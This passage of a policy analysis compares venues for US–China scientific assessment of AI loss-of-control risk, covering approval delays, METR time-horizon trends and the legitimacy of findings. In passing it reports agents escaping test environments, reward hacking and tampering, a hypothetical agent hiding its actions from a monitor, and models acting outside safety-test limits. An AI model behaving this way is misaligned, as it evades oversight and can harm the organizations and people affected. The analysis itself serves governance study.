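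### What a signature is worth

Defenders of government approval argue that it is worth some loss of strength in the findings. Navroz Dubash and two other IPCC authors wrote after the Berlin meeting that approval is what distinguishes IPCC reports from many other technical reports. A weaker finding that both governments have signed may also constrain them more than a stronger unsigned one, because their own negotiators, regulators and courts can quote it to them.

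Saudi Arabia's behavior in the IPCC gives this argument some support. For years its delegates questioned how certain scientists were about the causes of warming, but by 2022 they had largely moved on to the wording about fossil fuels. *The Politics of Approval* interprets this as a sign that a country may accept that it has lost some debates. The evidence for human-caused warming also became much stronger over those years, so the earlier signed summaries can explain only part of the shift.

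The argument holds when delegates have narrowed a finding, but not when they have made it vague. Two governments that signed "may not be fully reliable in all circumstances" would have committed themselves to nothing. But if both signed the invented sentence about agents with internet access, and a company then asked a regulator in either country to approve such an agent because its containment was reliable, the regulator could ask which new method had made it reliable.

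## Whether each venue can keep pace with AI development

A regulator could rely on that signed sentence about AI agents only while it was still true. The sentence is dated December 2026, and if the two governments took two years to sign it, it would describe systems that companies had long since replaced. The delay comes from setting up a body, writing and reviewing the text, and getting governments to approve it.

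### How long assessments have taken

| Assessment | Setting up | Writing and review | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel, preliminary report | Over 5 months (resolution August 26, 2025; members appointed February 2026) | 4 months (first meeting March 3, 2026; report July 1) | None |
| UN Panel, first thematic brief | Already done | Starting date not public; out on September 21, 2026, less than 4 weeks after OpenAI's technical report | None |
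| International AI Safety Report, interim report | 6 months, including the writing (mandate November 2023; report May 2024) | Included at left | None |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Already done | 8 more months (January 2025) | None |
| International AI Safety Report, Key Updates | Already done | Two short texts, in October and November 2025 | None |
| International AI Safety Report, second full edition | Already done | 12 months (planning from February 2025; report February 2026) | None |
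| Climate panel (IPCC) | Already done | 6 to 7 years per cycle | About 5 days per summary, within the cycle |
| Biodiversity platform (IPBES) | Already done | About 3 years per cycle | One plenary session, within the cycle |
| US National Academies, ordinary consensus study | A new task and sponsor for each study | Often about 18 months | None |
| US National Academies, fast-track climate review | Little, because the academies paid for it themselves | 6 weeks (August 7 to September 17, 2025) | None |

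The UN spent almost a year negotiating the resolution that founded its Panel, then took longer to appoint the members than the Panel took to write its first report. That report, from July, was only preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

A bilateral group would also need time to set up. The US–China AI talks took four months to start, and the Geneva experts of 1958 wrote their report in about two. If the group matched both times and got its summary approved in a month, its first text would appear after about seven months.

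The approval session takes up only a tiny part of the time the IPCC needs to produce a climate assessment. Even a special report takes years. Governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and approved its summary in October 2018.

The two governments could easily take longer to approve a short AI text than experts take to write it. If experts wrote a brief in a month and the governments took three months to respond, government review would account for three-quarters of the total time.

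The American academies' climate review is the best evidence that a careful body can work quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the academies finished their review before public comments closed. They met that deadline partly because they didn't have to negotiate a budget with a sponsor. They could also draw on decades of earlier climate assessments, while a committee on loss of control over AI would have only a few years of experiments and a handful of incidents.

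### What is doubling every four to seven months

*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune about the UN Scientific Panel on AI's July text, reports that the "task complexity" of AI doubles every four to seven months. The panel itself referred only to the length of "certain software tasks".

The measurements come from METR, the research nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method, which starts by estimating how long a human expert needs for each task, usually by paying experts to do it. METR then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed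 about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster than the expert.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. A chart in the UN Panel's report shows it falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. The range of four to seven months therefore mostly reflects a choice between the recent trend and the long-run one.

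Later estimates don't point to a slowdown on tasks of this kind. For cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models then beat that trend, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

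### What a delay costs

If *d* is the doubling time and *L* is the delay, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during the delay. If the doubling time is between four and seven months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 during a three-month delay, 3.3 to 8 during a 12-month delay, and 11 to 64 during a 24-month delay.

The delay that matters here is the time between a report's evidence cutoff and the day the governments sign. Setting up a body leaves governments without findings for longer, but it doesn't make the findings older when they arrive. The International AI Safety Report stopped taking in evidence about two months before its February 2026 edition was published. If Washington and Beijing signed a page of findings from that edition in February 2027, the evidence would be 14 months old, and the time horizon would be 4 to 11 times as long as it was at the cutoff.

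The same arithmetic shows how long a finding about what AI cannot do should stay true. Suppose the best agents have a 12-hour horizon, and scientists write that no agent has reached 48 hours. The horizon must double twice to reach 48 hours, so the finding should stay true for 8 to 14 months. If governments took two years to approve it, it would have been false for at least ten months by then.

These factors measure growth in the length of tasks, which is not the same as growth in ability or danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An eightfold increase could therefore be a large or a modest advance, depending on the starting length.

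The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts really need, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five to eight months of AI progress. An approval step of a month or two would therefore add less error to a finding about current abilities than the measurements may already contain.

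The sharpest disagreement is over whether benchmarks like METR's predict performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had implied. If the horizon for real work doubled every 12 months, it would grow only twofold during a one-year delay.

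For loss of control, it is probably safer to rely on the faster figures. Breaking out of a test environment resembles a benchmark task because the agent either gets out or doesn't, and it is more like the UK institute's cybersecurity tasks than like office work. Staying out of human control for months, however, would take more of the judgment that models still lack.

### Which findings go out of date

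Statements about what current systems can do go out of date first. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March 5, she considered that forecast "much too conservative", as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, compared with 5 hours for the best model when she made the forecast.

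Tests go out of date as well. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January and warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with them. If a text defined a dangerous system by its score on a named test, that test might need replacing before the governments had signed.

Explanations of how training produces unwanted goals should last much longer. During training, developers reward an agent for results that score well. If it can raise its score by exploiting a loophole (reward hacking) or by interfering with the scoring (reward tampering), training can reinforce that behavior. This explanation is based on how companies train agents, so it should hold for the next model unless they change the method. It may matter more as models improve. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human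 Control*, greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

An account of a single incident, such as what OpenAI's agents did between May and July 2026, will still be accurate in 2030 unless new disclosures correct the details, but readers will care less about models that nobody uses anymore.

Reassuring findings need the most care because they tend to become false as agents improve. For example, a finding that people can reliably stop an escaped agent may not hold for a more capable agent, whereas a finding that they cannot tends to stay true until somebody invents a better safeguard. An outdated reassurance might also lead a minister to approve a dangerous system, while an outdated warning might lead to wasted money on precautions. The two governments could let every reassuring finding lapse after, say, six months unless they renewed it.

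### Short briefs or a full report

People who want short, frequent texts base their argument on what the UN Panel calls an "evidence dilemma": by the time the evidence on an AI risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The Panel published its first brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post corrected versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. This is easy for scientists but would be harder for governments, because a signature on the first version would not cover the second, and each correction could reopen the negotiation.

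The case for working more slowly is that more people check the work. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the long cycles of climate and biodiversity assessments allow extensive review of drafts. Fudan University's center for AI governance, by contrast, praised the UN Panel's members for agreeing on their July report "in a very short time". Quick agreement is encouraging if the evidence was clear, but it can also mean that members had no time to object.

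The September brief has already drawn criticism that a slower review might have prevented. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel began with this incident, and argue that choosing a case about agents made an ordinary failure of security and oversight look like a new kind of danger. They also object to the brief's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply humanlike minds, but later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents.

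Outside reviewers with a few more weeks could have fixed that phrase. A report comparing twenty incidents would also answer much of the complaint about the choice of case, and the Panel itself notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. But more time would not settle the disagreement over Tucker and colleagues' main argument, that governments should hold companies liable for such failures rather than treat them as a technical problem.

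Governments could sign both briefs and full reports if they used them for different claims. A brief suits facts that the two sides can check quickly, such as what an agent did and which safeguard failed. Broader claims about causes are better suited to a full report, because they need evidence from many models and can wait a year without losing much value.

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report have an advantage for short texts because they already exist. Bengio's team published two Key Updates within about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Washington and Beijing could sign a few sentences from such an update while it was still current. A bilateral group would be too slow for the first incident it faced. Once established, it might produce the best incident briefs, because its members could ask both governments for the records. It would need a mandate that continued after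 its first text.

The yearly edition of the International AI Safety Report is the best fit for a full text. If the evidence cutoff were again two months before publication, and the governments signed a page of findings three months after publication, the time horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.4 in those five months. Approval by all the nominating countries would take longer, mostly because around 30 governments would need time to comment and prepare. A new UN plenary probably could not approve anything before late 2028, so it should stick to explanations and definitions.

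Parallel academy reviews could keep up better than their reputation suggests if they stop taking in evidence late enough. Suppose each review takes 18 months, and exchanging drafts and getting the governments' answers takes four more. If the academies' common cutoff were the start of the reviews, the evidence would be 22 months old at signing, and the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 9 to 45. If the cutoff were four months before the reviews were finished, the evidence would be eight months old, and the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.

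The academies could also move faster on a narrow question. The American side's six-week climate review is a precedent, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering can set up emergency projects. The governments' three-month response period would then be the longest stage, but they could agree in advance to shorten it to 30 days.

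## Who would accept the findings as legitimate

A signed finding helps only if people believe it, and they can doubt it for different reasons. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, separate three judgments that readers make about scientific advice: whether the science seems sound (credibility), whether it bears on a decision they have to make (salience), and whether the process was fair and took account of different people's interests (legitimacy).

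If the assessment found that no published method reliably keeps AI agents with internet access inside their test environments, a computer scientist would ask how many methods it covered. A regulator deciding whether to allow such an agent would find the finding highly relevant, while an agriculture minister might not. An official in Nairobi might accept the entire finding and still object that two foreign governments had chosen the question.

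Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment is likely to fail if its relevance, credibility or legitimacy is too low. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that didn't interest them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries complained that it included too few of their scientists. Improving one quality can also damage another. For example, involving officials can make the questions more useful but can also make the science look political.

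The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The research covered subjects such as water, farming and fisheries rather than rivalry between military powers, so it is more useful for identifying how a US–China text could fail than for predicting whether it would.

### Who has to believe it

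Advocates of a bilateral group are mostly thinking of security officials in Washington and Beijing, who want evidence about particular systems. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have "spooked" American officials into opening talks with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A summary of published research would probably alarm these officials less.

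The two governments may also want different things from the assessment. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the earlier talks mainly as a national security issue, while Beijing used them more to stabilize the overall relationship. If that is still true, a page of general findings could satisfy Chinese officials but seem pointless to American ones.

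Few of these officials could check the science themselves, given the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes. Cash and colleagues note that people in that position tend to judge the source instead of the evidence. A Pentagon official would probably ask whether American government testers had seen the results.

Legislators and the public have other concerns. Tanner and colleagues report that Western publics view AI negatively and that job losses are a primary worry. An assessment confined to loss of control would omit that worry. Legislators would find the assessment more useful if it addressed a decision they face, such as what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes pre-release requirements as the next topic for the two governments, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. A National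 Academies study would have an advantage in Congress, whose members can order one and question its authors. China's legislature does not openly oppose the leadership, so it would probably accept findings that Beijing had signed.

Scientists care more about how the authors reached their conclusions. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel has not explained how it handles disagreement or chooses its priorities. They want it to publish competing views and records of its deliberations. Dignum wanted the Panel to exist, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

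The Panel's descriptions of its agreement don't quite match. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, called the July findings "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. But the report describes only a broad consensus. The Panel could clear this up by publishing how many members supported each finding.

AI companies would bear the cost of any rules based on the findings, but their leaders disagree about whether developers should pace their most advanced work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for them to do so. García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang resisted it. A finding that nobody can reliably control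 advanced agents would strengthen the case for pacing. García Herrero sees commercial as well as philosophical motives behind the split, so a company's praise for a finding would be weak evidence that the finding was sound.

The other 190 or so states mostly depend on systems they did not build. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. The UN Panel has eight African members and ten from EU countries, a breadth of membership that neither a bilateral group nor a pair of national academies could match.

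### A club of two

Cai Cuihong's warning against a "closed club" of technological powers applies most directly to an assessment written by the US and China alone. At the UN, China has sided with developing countries in asking for every nation to be included, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Those countries could cite China's own position to object to a bilateral assessment.

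Europeans have a similar complaint. García Herrero fears "a G2 managing its own incidents bilaterally" while Europe, which has the most complete set of AI rules, has no seat.

The objection is also practical. Many countries must choose between closed American models and open Chinese ones, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The UN Scientific Panel on AI found that most also lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems. If Washington and Beijing signed a finding that people could reliably stop an escaped agent, a hospital in Peru would have to trust the two countries that would gain the most if it were true.

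Sun replies that the two countries would not be forming a "G2". He argues that their capabilities give them a duty to lead by example, and that no framework for governing AI can work without both. His view gets some support from July's private discussion, whose participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Cash and colleagues observe that people accept information more readily once others have accepted it.

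The United States and China each have governments that follow their lead, but some of those governments have little choice. Many signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, want reassurance that they will keep access to advanced American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A government in that position might repeat a US–China finding without thinking the process was fair, then drop it once it no longer needed the access.

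Other countries would probably accept US–China definitions and findings about the facts of an incident, but resist the two governments' view of which risks matter most. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica has suggested countries make their AI rules minimally compatible by 2027, starting with common terms and comparable risk categories. Regulators could use a US–China definition of loss of control for that purpose while disagreeing with the two governments' priorities.

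A joint statement that quoted the UN Panel would avoid much of the objection, because scientists from 37 countries wrote the Panel's text, though Washington and Beijing would still choose which sentences to quote. A bilateral group could invite reviewers from other countries, as the 1958 Geneva conference included experts from six other countries. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* describes developing countries as often peripheral to Trump's AI strategy, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to want reviewers from them.

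### One chair for two reports

Yoshua Bengio chaired both full editions of the International AI Safety Report and now co-chairs the UN Panel. Readers could easily mistake the two reports for independent confirmation of each other, even though he had a large part in both. A government that disliked their findings on loss of control could also attack both by calling him an activist.

Tucker and colleagues write that the UN report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers cannot tell whether the Panel prioritized these subjects because of the evidence or because of who its members were.

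Bengio acknowledges that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the UN. At the July briefing, he defended keeping that work separate from the Panel's. He argued that "truth" gets distorted when it mixes with "preferences", and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He also declined to predict how fast AI would advance, saying that some researchers expect a plateau, others expect continued exponential growth, and governments should prepare for both.

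He also has more influence over the Safety Report, where he has the final say on wording, than on the Panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair. Ressa said that getting so many people to agree pulled the Panel's text toward the center, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

The overlap is therefore a poor reason to reject either report, but it does mean that their agreement shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation. Two academy committees that had not shared their conclusions with each other would provide better confirmation. Choosing a different chair for a third edition of the Safety Report would help too.

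### Company employees and company evidence

The four UN Panel members who work mainly for big American technology firms are an obvious target for critics. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that some of those firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavorable research. An employee might also soften a sentence without being told to, to avoid trouble at work.

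The best argument for including company employees is that they know how companies build and test these systems. A university researcher might not know which logs a company keeps after an agent escapes, or which safeguards engineers routinely switch off during a test. Employees could explain this in general terms without revealing secrets. They also hold only a tenth of the seats, although a few people can have much more influence than that share suggests over a section that a small team drafts.

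Candidates for the Panel already have to disclose their conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no declarations for individual members in its report. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The Panel could publish its members' declarations and have those who work for companies withdraw from passages about their own employer. This would take little effort and keep most of the expertise.

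Removing the four would not change where the evidence comes from. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel warns about developers testing their own products, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their example of the doubling time for AI tasks is weaker than the others because it comes from METR, a research nonprofit, not a developer. But the general criticism holds, and it would apply to all four venues. Ressa made much the same point in July, saying that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

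Tucker and colleagues also want to know how much each donor gives the Panel and on what conditions. They report that the secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. Moving the secretariat would be harder than publishing a list of donations, but governments that already distrust the UN would notice the move more.

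### Whether scientists could disagree with their governments

Scientists in both countries have spoken out on AI risk, but a Chinese scientist can warn about loss of control fairly easily because Xi Jinping has given the same warning. Reporting that a leading Chinese model was unsafe would be harder. American scientists would face a similar difficulty with a finding that damaged an American company. They could probably publish it, but they might lose a grant or a government job as a result.

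Ressa said in July that national differences had not been the hardest part of the Panel's work, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". That is encouraging, but as co-chair she had a reason to stress unity, and a text limited to what everyone accepts would not show who had wanted to go further.

A secret ballot would make dissent safer, and the vote count alone could show that a finding had support from both countries. Suppose a bilateral group has eight American and eight Chinese scientists. If nine of them support a finding, at least one supporter must come from each country, and if 12 support it, at least four must come from each. No government would know for certain who had voted against the finding unless one country's members had all voted the same way.

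This would work less well on the UN Panel, which has only two American and two Chinese members. At least 39 of the 40 members would have to support a finding for readers to be sure that at least one member from each country did. The Panel could count the American and Chinese votes separately, but with only two people in each group, the ballot would hardly be secret.

### What each venue can see

Public evidence about misbehaving agents grew quickly in the summer of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that investigators also found Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Google's Gemini acting outside the intended limits of safety tests. Any of the four venues could compare these cases, and the Moonshot case would make it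 harder to present the problem as purely American.

According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risk internally beyond what the companies choose to publish. The table shows the access each venue could probably expect.

| Venue | Published research | Company incident reports | Government test results | Classified material |
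|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral expert group | All of it | Public reports, plus records that either government obtains and shares | Whatever the two governments agree to exchange | Perhaps short summaries; full records are unlikely |
| UN Panel | All of it | Public reports, plus anything companies volunteer | Mostly published results | Almost certainly none |
| International AI Safety Report | All of it | Public reports, plus comments from companies that review drafts | Mostly published results | Almost certainly none |
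| Parallel academy reviews | All of it | Public reports, plus records from companies in each academy's own country | Each academy's own government, if it cooperates | Possible within each country, but not for matched findings |

The bilateral group has the best chance of seeing evidence from both governments, but it would be less open about that evidence. For example, American testers might show it a secret record of an agent that hid its actions from a monitor for three weeks. If the group concluded that this kind of monitoring is unreliable and published the conclusion without the record, a scientist in Brazil could not check whether the agent really hid its actions or the monitor was just badly set up. The same scientist could look up every study the UN Panel cites, but the Panel might never learn about the agent.

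Defenders of the bilateral group could reply that the two governments would check each other. Chinese scientists would have good reason to look for mistakes in an American record, so their agreement would carry some weight even with people who could not see the record. This check depends on the two sides having conflicting interests. It would work badly if, for example, both governments wanted to reassure the public about a training method that companies in both countries use.

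The group should therefore never publish a reassuring finding based only on secret evidence. It could publish a warning on that basis, provided the side that did not supply the evidence had seen enough of it to object.

An independent examiner could narrow the gap further. Participants in the July discussion suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. Ressa called for independent evaluators to have access that protects privacy, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research priority. Under such an arrangement, a scientist from a third country could read the restricted records and publish an opinion on whether they supported the group's conclusion. Washington would probably refuse to show this scientist classified tests, but it might agree to share the records of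 a company incident.
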